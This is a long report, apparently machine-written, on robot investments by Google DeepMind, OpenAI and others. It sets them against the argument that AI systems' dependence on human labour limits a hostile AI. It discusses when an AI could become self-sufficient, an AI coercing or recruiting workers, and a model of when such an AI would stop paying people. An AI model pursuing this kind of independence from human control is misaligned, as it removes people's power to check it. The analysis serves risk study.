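# Robotics investment by frontier AI developers and big technology firms

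## Why AI depends on human workers, and how robots could change that

Many of the largest companies in AI also invest in robots. Google DeepMind develops models that control robots, OpenAI has a robot program, Tesla is building a humanoid called Optimus, Amazon runs robots in its warehouses, and Nvidia funds robot startups. A humanoid robot has roughly human proportions, with two arms and usually two legs, and is meant for places designed for people. Some of these companies are frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, mostly on text, code and images. Others mainly sell cars, chips or retail goods.

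Companies have a commercial reason to invest in robotics because physical labor is expensive and, in some trades, scarce. The investment also matters for AI safety because AI systems depend on people to mine the materials for their hardware and to manufacture, install, power and repair it. Some writers think this dependence gives people some protection, because an AI system with harmful aims would still need human workers. Machines that could do all of this work would remove that protection. In this report, "physical self-sufficiency" means that AI systems and machines could maintain and replace their own hardware and power supply without human workers.

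### The physical chain behind a running model

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, described the supply chain behind AI in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. Specialized mines produce quartz pure enough for semiconductors. Manufacturers turn the quartz into silicon wafers, and chip plants use lithography machines to pattern circuits onto the wafers. Construction crews build data centers to house the finished chips, and other crews build the energy sources that power them.

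Fab workers hold most of the hard-won knowledge in this chain. Cotra debated the point in 2026 with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* They discuss Lee's thought experiment in which everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes but the machines and textbooks remain. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs and what goes wrong without those settings. He suspects that machines already do most of the routine work in a fab and that people stay on to fix them, though he says he doesn't know the industry well enough to hold a strong view.

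AI hardware depends on several more factories between the fab and the data center. Globaia's *AI Backbone* (2026), a map of the supply chain, includes packaging plants and the fabs that make the stacked memory used in AI accelerators. Assembly workers then mount the chips on boards, fit the boards into servers and racks, and test them.

The best workforce figures are for construction. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, by Navin Girishankar and Karl Smith of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimates that each megawatt of new data center capacity takes about five person-years of skilled labor, and each megawatt of new generating capacity about six. A one-gigawatt campus with new power plants to match would take about 11,000 person-years. Electricians would spend 1.8 million hours on the data center, roughly a year's work for 900 of them. Across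 three scenarios, the United States needs between 63,000 and about 140,000 skilled tradespeople beyond its current capacity by 2030. The scenarios are sensitivity tests, not predictions, but any of these figures would mean a shortage because an apprenticeship takes four or five years.

Labor is a small part of a data center's cost compared with hardware and energy, but delays are expensive. By the same analysis, a site left idle by a shortage of electricians can tie up hundreds of millions of dollars. Google, the parent company of a frontier AI developer, announced a $10 million grant in April 2025 to train electricians.

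After a data center opens, technicians replace failed servers and cables, operators run the power plants, and line crews repair the grid. Users also need a connection. According to Globaia, roughly 600 submarine cable systems carry about 99 percent of intercontinental internet traffic. On land, Lee points out, someone has to climb a pole or enter a crawl space to replace a fiber.

Nobody has counted this workforce as a whole. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people. A precise count would be hard because the miners and truck drivers who serve the AI industry also serve everyone else.

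### The dependence argument

The idea that machines might one day stop needing people is older than the field of AI safety. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) credits Alan Turing with an early version of the argument, in 1951. It describes AI systems that could sustain and expand an economy with no people in it, at which point "humanity would lose its trade leverage" over what the systems do. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, put it more bluntly at a conference in May 2023, saying that AI may keep people around for a while "to keep the power stations running, but after that, maybe not" (Brown, *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*).

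Others find the first half of Hinton's sentence reassuring. The forum post *one does not simply replace the humans* argues that an AI system, whatever its goal, would probably do better by keeping people around, since they already provide the physical infrastructure. To replace them, it would have to handle every step itself, from silicon mining to chip manufacturing, metal casting and final assembly, and building all that would take a long time.

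Cotra turned the idea into a milestone that people can forecast. In Planned Obsolescence, she defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power supply, factories and robots that support them, such that if every human died tomorrow, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely". Solar panels and processors last for years, so a capable system with a few working robots might get by for some time on what people left behind. To meet Cotra's definition, it would also have to replace those things when they wore out, and then expand. She writes that AI systems "would need to be self-sufficient before they actually wipe out every last person", or they would fail too.

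That inference holds only for a system that understands its own needs, plans competently, and has goals that require it to keep running. It also covers only the worst outcome. Cotra thinks it is plausible that AI systems could take control of the world and keep it while still relying on people for key physical tasks.

Cotra and Lee agree that people in such an arrangement might wear cameras and earpieces while an AI system told them what to do with their hands. Lee, the more skeptical of the two, thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots could replace the people, but he doubts that people would put up with it. He expects such a society to need tens of millions of workers, because the jobs are spread across the world and a mine in Chile needs somebody in Chile. Cotra thinks that millions of robots might leave only thousands of jobs for people, few enough for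 an AI system to plausibly coerce or recruit the workers.

### Whether dependence protects people

Mohseni (2026) formally models the economics of this situation in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* and doubts that being needed is enough to keep people well off. The model requires only that AI systems act as if they pursue goals, which can differ from what their developers intended. Mohseni does not claim that the systems have inner wants.

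The core of it takes a few lines. People and AI divide one unit of resources, with share $x$ going to people and $1-x$ to the AI. Let $\kappa$ be the AI's output per unit of resources, and let $\theta$ be its independence, the fraction of its productivity that would survive if people stopped working. An AI with no concern for people compares two amounts. If it gives people enough to keep them at work, it produces $\kappa(1-x)$. If it does without them and takes everything, it produces $\kappa\theta$. Keeping people pays only when

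$$x < 1-\theta .$$

The capability term $\kappa$ cancels out, so in this model a more capable AI is no more or less willing to give up resources for human work, as long as it needs that work just as much. Robots enter through $\theta$, the share of the AI's output that machines could preserve without any people. If that share is 70 percent, the AI would give up at most 30 percent of resources to keep its workforce, and at $\theta = 1$ it would give up none. With a 30 percent limit, no bargain can make people as well off as they were before AI if that takes 40 percent of resources. A bargain could still do so if AI has made resources so productive in human hands that 10 percent is enough.

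The inequality gives only the most that an AI would pay. Mohseni argues that it could pay less in practice, because bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks broke down. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power will offer people just enough to keep them working, or what they could keep without a deal, whichever is more. Either amount can be less than what people had before AI, even at $\theta = 0$, when the AI cannot function without them. Competition among workers lowers the payment further. If an AI can buy the same labor from any of several groups, the groups undercut each other until none gains from the trade. On this account, electricians would have leverage through a union that controlled all their labor, but almost none individually.

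Mohseni compares AI's dependence on human workers to American farms' past dependence on horses and mules. Being needed did not secure the animals good conditions, and their population fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles took over the work.

The claim that $\theta$ will rise as AI becomes more capable is an assumption of the model, not a result, and $\theta$ may never reach 1 if new tasks for people keep appearing. Even an AI that no longer needed human workers would not necessarily harm people. If it could get what it wants without using anything they own, it would leave them as well off as before. Mohseni accepts this, but replies that an AI with open-ended goals would compete with people for land, energy and materials.

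The argument can also be read without assuming that AI ever acquires goals of its own. The other party is then whoever controls the AI, and the same inequality describes how much the owners of a robot workforce need everybody else. This reading applies directly to the companies now paying for robots. Under either reading, Mohseni advises tracking how much of the labor, chips and power behind AI still requires people, as well as how capable AI has become.

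### Fixed, mobile and humanoid robots

Forecasts of when AI could do without human workers differ widely. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at under 10 percent within twenty years, with a median estimate of fifty years and a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. Much of their disagreement stems from different views on which kind of robot will do the work.

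The fixed industrial robot, the oldest kind, is an arm bolted to the factory floor. It repeats a programmed motion quickly for years, such as welding the same seam on every car body, and relies on a conveyor or a person to bring it the part. A mobile warehouse robot carries shelves or bins from place to place, usually on wheels over a flat floor, but most have no hands. A humanoid robot can move around and has two arms, so in principle it can walk to a shelf, pick up a part, carry it over and load it into a machine designed for a human operator.

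Legs and hands make a robot more versatile, but they add motors that wear out, and a robot that has to balance can fall. Lee argues that for most tasks a simpler robot is cheaper, sturdier and easier to repair, and does 90 percent of the job if a person sets the box of parts beside it. Even simple robots spread slowly, and his example is Starship, whose wheeled robot delivers food at four miles an hour. After seeing it work well on a university campus, Lee wrote that such robots seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company was much bigger, but the robots were still not everywhere.

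Robot makers want a general-purpose machine because each fixed robot needs engineers to design a workstation around it, which pays off only where one task repeats in huge numbers. The jobs that remain for people are mostly varied and occasional, and no one will build a special machine for each. A single design that could do many of them would sell in quantities large enough to bring its cost down, and customers could use it without rebuilding their premises. Cotra expects physical work to follow the pattern of software. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess one at a time, with special methods, but coding, conversation and essay writing all arrived at about the same time, once developers trained models on a broad range of text. She thinks today's humanoids are held back more by the models that control them than by their hardware. Those models learn largely from recordings of people performing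 tasks.

Lee expects specialized robots to take over 95 to 99 percent of a job while a person keeps the rest. If he is right, output could grow many times over and AI would still need people at every site. He therefore treats the spread of humanoids as the warning sign. Cotra would count any automation that takes over more of the chain, humanoid or not.

### Five questions for each case

Promotional videos can't settle these questions, because a robot can look capable while a person does much of the work. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot remotely to do a job or record training data. For example, an operator in a headset might move the robot's arms to fold a towel. The intervention rate is how often a person must step in to correct, reset or rescue a robot, such as once in every 200 parts. Cycle time is the number of seconds a production line allows for one repetition of a task.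 If a car body arrives every 60 seconds, a robot that needs 90 seconds to load its part holds up the line, even if it does the job well.

With those terms in hand, five questions show how far a given robot has reduced the need for people.

1. Which tasks does the robot do? Moving bins across a warehouse is a long way from rewiring a substation, and the chain behind AI includes both.
2. How much human help does it need? The answer includes teleoperators, people who clear faults, and whoever lays out the parts beforehand. Ten robots that need ten attendants have replaced nobody.
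3. How many units work now, as opposed to being planned? Companies often announce a factory's design capacity, the output it is built to reach, years before it produces anything close to that number.
4. Who makes and repairs it? Lee's test is a robot whose elbow motor fails after a week and has to go back to the factory. If people build the robots and people mend them, the dependence has moved to another workplace.
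5. Is its maker or funder a frontier AI developer? A carmaker that automates its own assembly line needs fewer assembly workers. A company that trains the most capable models and also controls the robots could put both to work on its own data centers and power supply.

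## Google DeepMind's robot models, from RT-2 to Gemini Robotics

Google DeepMind trains Gemini, one of the leading families of general-purpose models, and adapts it to control robots. It supplies the software, and other companies build the robots. The work began at Google in 2022, a year before Google merged its AI teams into Google DeepMind.

### SayCan: choosing from a menu of skills

A language model can list the steps for cleaning up a spilled drink, but it only outputs text, which can't move a robot's arm. It also has no information about the room, so it may suggest using a vacuum cleaner when there isn't one. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn et al., 2022) addressed both problems with a system called SayCan. Its wheeled robot had several hundred short skills, such as finding a sponge or going to the table, each with a controller that handled the movement, so the language model only had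 to pick the next skill.

To pick it, SayCan gives every skill a score, the product of two probabilities:

$$\text{score} = p(\text{useful next step} \mid \text{instruction}) \times p(\text{skill succeeds} \mid \text{what the robot sees})$$

SayCan scores each skill by multiplying two numbers, one from the language model and one from a separate network that estimates from the camera image whether the robot could carry out the skill now. Suppose the language model gives "pick up the vacuum cleaner" 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.3. With no vacuum cleaner in view, the second network might give those skills 0.05 and 0.8, so "find a sponge" scores higher, at 0.24 against 0.025. The robot performs that skill, SayCan adds the step to the text, and the scoring repeats until "done" scores highest.

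Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. It planned a correct sequence for 84 percent of them, and the robot completed 74 percent. SayCan was limited to skills that engineers had already taught the robot, and the controllers gained nothing from what the language model had learned from the web.

### How RT-2 turns movement into text

Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, removed the menu by having one model do both jobs. They called it a vision-language-action model, meaning one that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Most of the robot models Google DeepMind has released since then are of this type.

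Google DeepMind built RT-2 from vision-language models, which take an image and a question and output text. These models had already been trained on about a billion captioned images from the web. Google DeepMind then trained them further on about 130,000 robot demonstrations, which people had recorded with 13 robots over 17 months in an office kitchen. Each demonstration has a short label, such as "pick 7up can".

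To fit this data into a text model, the team wrote each movement as a string of eight numbers, such as 1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255. The first number controls whether the robot ends the task. The next three shift the gripper in the three directions of space, three more rotate it, and the last sets how far it opens. The team divided the range of each of the last seven quantities into 256 equal steps. If one command could move the gripper up to 10 centimeters in either direction, a step would be a little under a millimeter.

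A training example then looks like any other question about a picture. The model gets the camera image and a question about what the robot should do to complete the task, and the right answer is the string of numbers. When the model controls a robot, the software allows it to output only valid movement numbers. The robot makes the small movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the model produces the next string.

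Brohan and colleagues kept training the model on web data alongside the robot data, which made up between half and two thirds of the total. This helped the model retain what it had learned from the web. The largest version's success rate on unfamiliar tasks was about ten percentage points lower when it was trained on robot data alone. A smaller version with no web training succeeded on only 9 percent of these tasks.

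The team ran about 6,000 trials. More than 200 instructions covered tasks from the training data with the objects in new positions, and about 280 others used objects, backgrounds or rooms the robot had not seen. The team also ran the same tests on RT-1, an earlier and much smaller Google model trained on the same demonstrations but not on general image-and-text data.

| Model | Parameters | Familiar tasks | New objects (hard cases) | New rooms (hard cases) | All unfamiliar tasks |
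|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 35 million | 92% | 43% | 14% | 32% |
| RT-2, PaLM-E version | 12 billion | 93% | 76% | 33% | 62% |
| RT-2, PaLI-X version | 55 billion | 91% | 62% | 35% | 62% |

Web training made no difference to tasks the robot had practiced, but it roughly doubled success on tasks it had not. It also let the robot follow instructions that nobody had demonstrated, such as moving a banana to the sum of two plus one. On a set of such instructions, the 55-billion-parameter version succeeded 60 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for RT-1. However, the PaLM-E version's earlier training included robot images similar to some of the test scenes, but no robot movements.

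RT-2's physical skills were limited to those in its demonstrations, and it learned no new motions from the web, according to Brohan and colleagues. It did poorly at grasping objects by the handle, wiping with a towel, using tools and folding. Later models can do some of these tasks, but the limit still affects the field because text and images are plentiful, while someone has to collect data about movement, usually by moving a robot.

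### Why RT-2 was slow

The 55-billion-parameter version issued only one to three commands a second. It was too large for a robot's onboard computer, so Brohan and colleagues ran it on Google's chips in the cloud and had the robot query it over the network. For each command, the robot had to send a new image to the cloud and wait for the model to generate eight numbers, one after another, and send them back. A 5-billion-parameter version managed about five commands a second but succeeded less often on unfamiliar tasks.

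A robot that receives two commands a second can pick up a stationary can but can't catch something that slips, because it is acting on a picture that may be half a second old. Larger models handled unfamiliar situations better, but smaller ones reacted faster.

*Gemini Robotics: Bringing AI into the Physical World* (2025), the technical report on the first Gemini Robotics model, describes how Google DeepMind split the model in two to work around the delay of running a large model. The large part runs in the cloud and responds in under 160 milliseconds, and a small part on the robot turns its output into movements. The system produces a short run of movements at a time, so the robot can carry out one batch while the cloud works on the next. The delay from camera to movement is about a quarter of a second, but the robot still receives 50 commands a second.

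### Pooling data from many robots

RT-2 learned from one type of robot in one building, so a laboratory with a different arm would have had to collect its own demonstrations from scratch. In 2023 Google DeepMind and 21 institutions tried to fix this with *Open X-Embodiment*, a shared collection of more than a million recorded episodes from 22 types of robot.

One robot can benefit from another's data. Retraining RT-2 on the pooled collection raised its success rate from 27 to 76 percent on skills that appeared in a different robot's recordings but not in those of the robot under test. Like the RT-2 results, this finding is now part of the field's history, but it bears directly on how quickly robots could spread. Having to collect 17 months of demonstrations for every new machine would hold back new designs, but if skills carry over, the cost of each demonstration is spread across all the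 robots that can use it.

### Gemini Robotics and the return of the planner

In March 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemini Robotics, a vision-language-action model based on Gemini 2.0. The company trained it mostly on data from ALOHA 2, a two-armed robot with simple grippers, but it could also control the Franka arms found in many university laboratories. Google DeepMind also adapted it to Apollo, a humanoid built by the Texas company Apptronik. Unlike RT-2, it could fold origami and pack a snack into a Ziploc bag.

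These skills still depended on a lot of human work. According to the technical report, operators spent 12 months recording thousands of hours of demonstrations by teleoperation. The general version succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on half of the 20 tasks the team tried. For six long tasks, including the origami and packing a lunch box, the team trained specialized versions on 2,000 to 5,000 extra demonstrations each, and these succeeded 79 percent of the time on average.

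A second model, Gemini Robotics-ER (short for embodied reasoning), came out alongside it. It is a planner that answers questions about physical scenes, such as where to grasp a mug or which step comes next, but doesn't move the robot itself. Version 1.5, available by September 2025, was the first Gemini Robotics model that Google opened to all developers, according to *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* (Byrne and Xia, 2025). It can search the web and call a vision-language-action model as a tool.

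The arrangement resembles SayCan, with a slow planner directing a faster controller. SayCan's language model chose each step from a fixed list, whereas the newer planner can describe a step in ordinary words for the controller to attempt. To sort rubbish by local rules, a robot might need a web search, then a plan, then a series of movements. The planner handles the search and the plan, and checks the video to see whether each movement worked.

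The action model that came with it, Gemini Robotics 1.5, reasons in text before it acts. It also learns "across embodiments" (Google DeepMind, 2025), so training on one robot body speeds up learning on another. A smaller version that runs on the robot without an internet connection had come out in June, according to the dates in Product Hunt's *Gemini Robotics* (2025). That matters for sites with poor connections, and it means the robot keeps working if someone cuts its link to the cloud.

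### Whole bodies and five-fingered hands in 2026

Google DeepMind updated the planner to version 1.6 in April 2026, according to Roo's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Explained*. It made a larger update on July 30, releasing a new planner, action model and on-device model together.

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the first of these models to control a humanoid's whole body. Earlier versions controlled only the upper body, at a table. When asked to put a watering can in a green bin on the bottom shelf, Apptronik's Apollo 2 walks to the table, picks up the can, steps over to the shelves and places it in the bin. Parada concedes that the robots still need to move faster.

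The on-device model can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples, even if the robot has a different shape and sensors. That is far fewer than the 130,000 demonstrations behind RT-2, but the comparison overstates the improvement because the on-device model has already learned from data recorded by earlier robots.

The new planner, ER 2, keeps track of a task over several minutes of video. In one test reported in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), it sorted each video frame into one of five levels of progress, from barely started to nearly finished. It chose the right level 57.4 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Another test asks for the exact moment of an event, such as when to stop pouring coffee. ER 2 scored 91.3 percent on this test, and its estimates were off by an average of 0.96 seconds, which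 is harmless when a robot is stacking boxes but too long when a cup is about to overflow.

ER 2 can also read dials, gauges and digital displays, which is much of a plant inspector's work. It can pause a humanoid robot when a person comes near and restart it once the area is clear.

Hands were the weak point. HumanoidGuide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists the success rates Google DeepMind published for Apollo 2, which used hands with five fingers and 22 separate joint movements, and for the two-armed Franka Duo, which used two-fingered grippers.

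| Hardware | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Five-fingered hands on Apollo 2 | Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tying a trash bag | 44% |
| | Sealing a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Using a dustpan | 32% |
| Two-fingered grippers on Franka Duo | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| | Sorting tools into kits | 78.9% |
| | General picking and placing | 74.2% |

The tasks differ, so the table can't show that grippers are better than hands, but it gives some support to Lee's view that simpler machines will do most jobs sooner. The light bulb tasks are the most informative, because the same robot removed a bulb 92 percent of the time and inserted one 36 percent of the time. Removing a bulb only requires gripping and turning it, while inserting one requires lining up the thread first. Repairs usually involve both removing a failed part and fitting a new one.

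On November 10, 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, which was still the newest model in the series in early December. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable vision-language-action model. According to the Chinese trade report *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (智东西, 2026), Google DeepMind tested it in the laboratory on more than 200 tasks. Success rates rose by 30 to 100 percent over an earlier model, depending on the type of task, and speed rose by 20 to 30 percent. The gains in success are relative, so a rise of 100 percent means that the rate doubled.

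Some individual tasks improved far more. Closing the lid of a black toolbox went from 0 to 93 percent, taking a mug off a hook and setting it on a table went from 29 to 75, and sweeping rubbish into a dustpan with a brush went from 0 to 52. The July model had already reached 32 percent on a dustpan task, so the two sets of tests must differ in the task, the hardware or the baseline model. The dustpan figures therefore don't reliably measure progress between July and November.

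Google DeepMind's product page for *Gemini Robotics 2.5* advertises "human-level dexterity", but getting rubbish into a dustpan half the time falls short of that. Still, in three years these models have gone from being unable to fold a towel to tying bows on gift boxes and transferring liquids with a pipette.

### The test at Mercedes-Benz

The November release also included a test on working production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes Apollo 2 doing a job called kitting, in which it takes metal brackets out of a bulk bin in the order the line will need them and puts them in the matching containers. The planner kept track of the overall job while the action model moved the arms and hands. The robot worked autonomously and succeeded 96 percent of the time.

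That is the strongest result in the series because it comes from a factory, not a laboratory. Google DeepMind described the work as a proof of concept, and the result is hard to interpret because the company did not publish the number of trials, how long the robot ran or the line's cycle time. The number of trials greatly affects how precise a success rate is. A robot that succeeds in 24 of 25 trials has a 96 percent success rate, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80 to 99 percent. With 960 successes in 1,000 trials, the range would narrow to about 95 to 97 percent.

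At a 96 percent success rate, a robot handling one bracket a minute would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift, and someone would have to notice and correct each failure. If the figure refers to single brackets and a container holds ten, about a third of the containers would have at least one mistake. A planner that detects its own errors and tries again would reduce these failures, though the 96 percent may already include such retries.

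Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said that a few weeks of additional training improved the model considerably and that it lost little performance when it moved to the real line, as 宋 (2026) reported in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*. That is faster than the months engineers can spend on a conventional robot cell, but it still takes weeks of specialist work for one task with one kind of part.

### Bodies that Google doesn't make

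Google bought Boston Dynamics, known for its walking robots, in 2013 and sold it to SoftBank four years later. Hyundai now controls the company. Everyday Robots, a unit of Google's parent Alphabet, built the wheeled robots used in SayCan and RT-2 and was closed in 2023. Alphabet launched another unit, Intrinsic, in 2021 to make industrial robots easier to program. It moved Intrinsic into Google in early 2026, which put the unit's factory software under the same management as the Gemini models.

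Since then Google has relied on partners, under agreements that vary in how binding they are. The least binding only give access to the models. The *Gemini Robotics* page on Kris Yotam's wiki lists Agile Robots, Agility Robotics, Boston Dynamics and Enchanted Tools as early testers. Testers can try a model on their own machines without any obligation to sell a robot that uses it. In 2026 Google still limited its action models to partners but let any developer use the planner. The planner ER 2 can pass instructions to any action model, so a robot maker could use it with its own controller.

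Boston Dynamics' *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics* describes one such trial. At a 2025 hackathon, staff connected the ER 1.5 planner to Spot, a four-legged robot that the company sells for work in factories and power plants, and Spot then tidied shoes and soda cans in a house. Normally an engineer would write out each step of such a mission in code. In January 2026, Boston Dynamics and Google DeepMind also agreed to work on putting Gemini models into Atlas, the humanoid that Hyundai wants for its car plants.

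Google's closest partner is Apptronik. The two companies announced their partnership in December 2024. According to *Apptronik Apollo Review* (Fankhauser, 2026), Apptronik raised $520 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $5.5 billion, with Google and Mercedes-Benz among the lead backers. Mercedes-Benz also hosts Apptronik's best-known test, so it is well placed to see poor results but has a financial interest in good ones.

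The partnership also supplies data. In July 2026 Apptronik opened Robot Park, a 90,000-square-foot site in Austin where Apollo 2 robots collect real-world data for training with Google DeepMind (Abdullahi, 2026, *Apptronik Debuts New Apollo 2 Humanoid, Launches 90,000-Square-Foot ‘Robot Park’*). This data may be worth more to Google than its shares in Apptronik because recordings of humanoids at work, unlike web text, come only from companies that have humanoids.

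Apptronik's largest agreement is with a customer, GXO, which runs warehouses for other firms. In November 2026 GXO agreed to expand its work with Apptronik to up to 1,000 Apollo robots over four years. The expansion depends on successful trials, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). GXO would pay for the robots as a service instead of buying them.

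### The five questions for Google's robots

The tasks are still light handling. Apollo sorts brackets in car plants, and elsewhere the models do household chores, pack and sort objects, and handle small amounts of liquid in demonstrations. The closest match to the physical work behind AI is power plant inspection, which a planning model that reads gauges could do with a robot like Spot. None of these tasks comes close to wiring a data center or maintaining a chip-making machine.

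People help at every stage. Operators record the demonstrations, engineers retrain the model for each new job, and someone on site has to deal with failures. Google DeepMind has not published an intervention rate for the Mercedes-Benz test. People may also have to guard against misuse, however dexterous the robot is. With version 2.5, Google DeepMind published a test of hundreds of harmful requests disguised as ordinary ones. The ER 2 planner resisted 82 percent of them, and Gemini 4 Argon, a newer general-purpose model, resisted 99.5 percent.

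The number of Apollo robots in regular paid work is probably small. Google and Apptronik talk about pilots, and the 1,000 robots for GXO are an upper limit for 2030. In Koetsier's interview *Apptronik CEO on Apollo 3, Robot Park, and Google DeepMind*, Cardenas discussed why today's humanoids are still mostly prototypes and why the next model, Apollo 3, will be Apptronik's first real product.

Apptronik makes the robots, and Cardenas wants a supply chain that can build millions of them. For now, that requires more factory workers and technicians. If Apollo robots eventually help assemble new ones, fewer of these workers will be needed, but sorting brackets is a small part of assembling a robot.

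Google is a frontier AI developer that owns part of a humanoid maker, and its models already run in machines from several other makers. It also operates some of the world's largest data centers. If the models became good enough to do the work in those data centers, Google could use them without building a robot company, by sending an update to machines its partners had already sold.

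## OpenAI's robot program and general-purpose models that control robots

Google DeepMind trains specialized models on robot data and leaves the robots themselves to its partners. OpenAI has changed its approach several times. It trained a robot hand, closed that program, backed two humanoid startups and then began hiring engineers to build its own humanoid. Since September 2026, outside researchers have found that its general-purpose GPT-6 models can control robots directly, and in November OpenAI reorganized its robotics work around that ability.

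### The Dactyl hand

OpenAI's first robotics team worked on Dactyl, a controller for a five-fingered robot hand. In 2018 the hand learned to turn an object in its fingers, and in 2019 it solved a Rubik's Cube one-handed. The team trained the controller without recordings of people turning cubes, using a simulator that kept changing the friction, weights, delays and disturbances, a technique called automatic domain randomization. A real hand never behaves exactly like a simulated one, but a controller trained under many simulated conditions is more likely to cope with the difference.

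OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2020. Wojciech Zaremba, the cofounder who led it, confirmed the closure in 2021 and blamed a shortage of data, according to *OpenAI 重新造机器人* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. Robot data has to include touch, joint positions and failed grasps, much of which never appears in internet videos. OpenAI put its resources into language models instead and released ChatGPT in late 2022.

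### From partners to its own hardware

OpenAI returned to robotics as an investor. Its startup fund led a $23.5 million funding round for the humanoid maker 1X in 2023. In 2024 OpenAI invested in another humanoid startup, Figure, and agreed to develop AI models for its robots. OpenAI also rebuilt its own robotics team that year. Figure ended the partnership in February 2025. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock, argued that a company can't outsource a robot's AI because the AI and the hardware have to be developed together. Figure then released its own vision-language-action model, Helix.

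OpenAI's hiring suggests that it came to agree with Adcock. On September 19, 2026, a search for "robotics" on its careers page returned 27 jobs, up from 11 in May, Huxiu reports. OpenAI wanted engineers to design gears and custom actuators, the motor units that move a robot's joints, and to build test benches that measure their torque, heat and wear. An advertisement for a supply-chain manager described OpenAI as "a growing hardware company" and outlined a path from prototypes to high-volume manufacturing. The advertisements don't show what OpenAI has built, but they suggest that it plans to develop robot hardware as well as software.

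OpenAI has also set out to produce the data it lacked in 2020. Its job advertisement for an *Operations Program Manager* describes data collection facilities in San Francisco where operators work at robot stations. The manager tracks cycle time, downtime, data quality and each operator's productivity. Another advertisement sought a field engineer to keep many of these stations running with almost no downtime.

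Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has confirmed that the company is building a humanoid robot and aims to unveil it in 2027. Parvez (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Building A Humanoid Robot* that Altman considers the robot's "brain" harder to create than its body. According to OpenAI's advertisements, its early robots should help skilled workers build infrastructure, and a later goal is personal robots for everyone.

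### The November 2026 reorganization

In November 2026 OpenAI confirmed to Fortune that it had dissolved its stand-alone robotics team. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, reports that the robotics researchers joined the main research group under Mark Chen, the chief research officer. The applied robotics and hardware staff joined the larger Applied organization under Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Before the change, OpenAI had reserved a booth at that week's CoRL, a leading robotics conference, but Shao found it empty.

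OpenAI described the move as a way to speed up its robotics work. At the start of 2026, its researchers had expected to build robot AI on models such as Sora, its video generator, because a model that makes realistic video has to capture, to some extent, how objects move. Then GPT-6 Astra and other general-purpose models proved able to control robots without a special robot model, so OpenAI moved the researchers to the teams that train those general-purpose models. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that OpenAI probably sees robotics as "no longer a special problem" and expects it to follow from general intelligence, as coding tools did.

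Shao also reports that OpenAI is under pressure to cut costs. It reportedly lost $10.9 billion in its most recent quarter, is trying to close a funding round, and may go public in early 2027. Altman told staff in 2025 to abandon "side quests", and the company has since dropped Sora.

The two explanations are compatible, because a company that expects its main model to learn robotics can save money by not training another one. But they imply different things for the hardware. A humanoid needs parts, suppliers and test equipment long before it earns anything, so a company that mainly wanted to save money would probably cut it early. In November OpenAI kept its hardware staff and said it was still committed to general-purpose robots. The 2027 demonstration will be a better test of that commitment than the company's statements.

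### How GPT-6 Astra controls a robot arm

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The following week Thijs Simonian, who worked on robotics at OpenAI, posted a video in which the model painted a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge using a cheap robot arm and brushes. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, calls the result after five attempts "astonishingly good". Other researchers soon connected the model to robot arms, robot hands and humanoid robots.

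*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such setup. At each turn the model receives pictures from three cameras, one on the robot's head and one on each wrist, and the current positions of both grippers. It reasons about what it sees, then issues a command either to move or to give up.

A move command sets up to 14 numbers, seven for each arm. Three give the gripper's target position, three give its angle, and one sets how far it opens. To lift a block, the model might change only the height of the right gripper, from 0.80 to 0.95 meters. Conventional software then calculates how far each joint must turn to put the gripper there, a step called inverse kinematics, and sends the joints commands 25 times a second. If the arm can't reach the target, the software returns an error and the arm stays still. After each movement, the model receives new pictures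 and the distance by which the gripper missed its target, perhaps 20 millimeters, so it can correct the error on its next turn. The model has at most 100 turns per attempt.

The researchers did not train the model further for robot control, so it has to work out each movement from what it has already learned about space and objects.

### Blocks, puzzle pieces and damaged hardware

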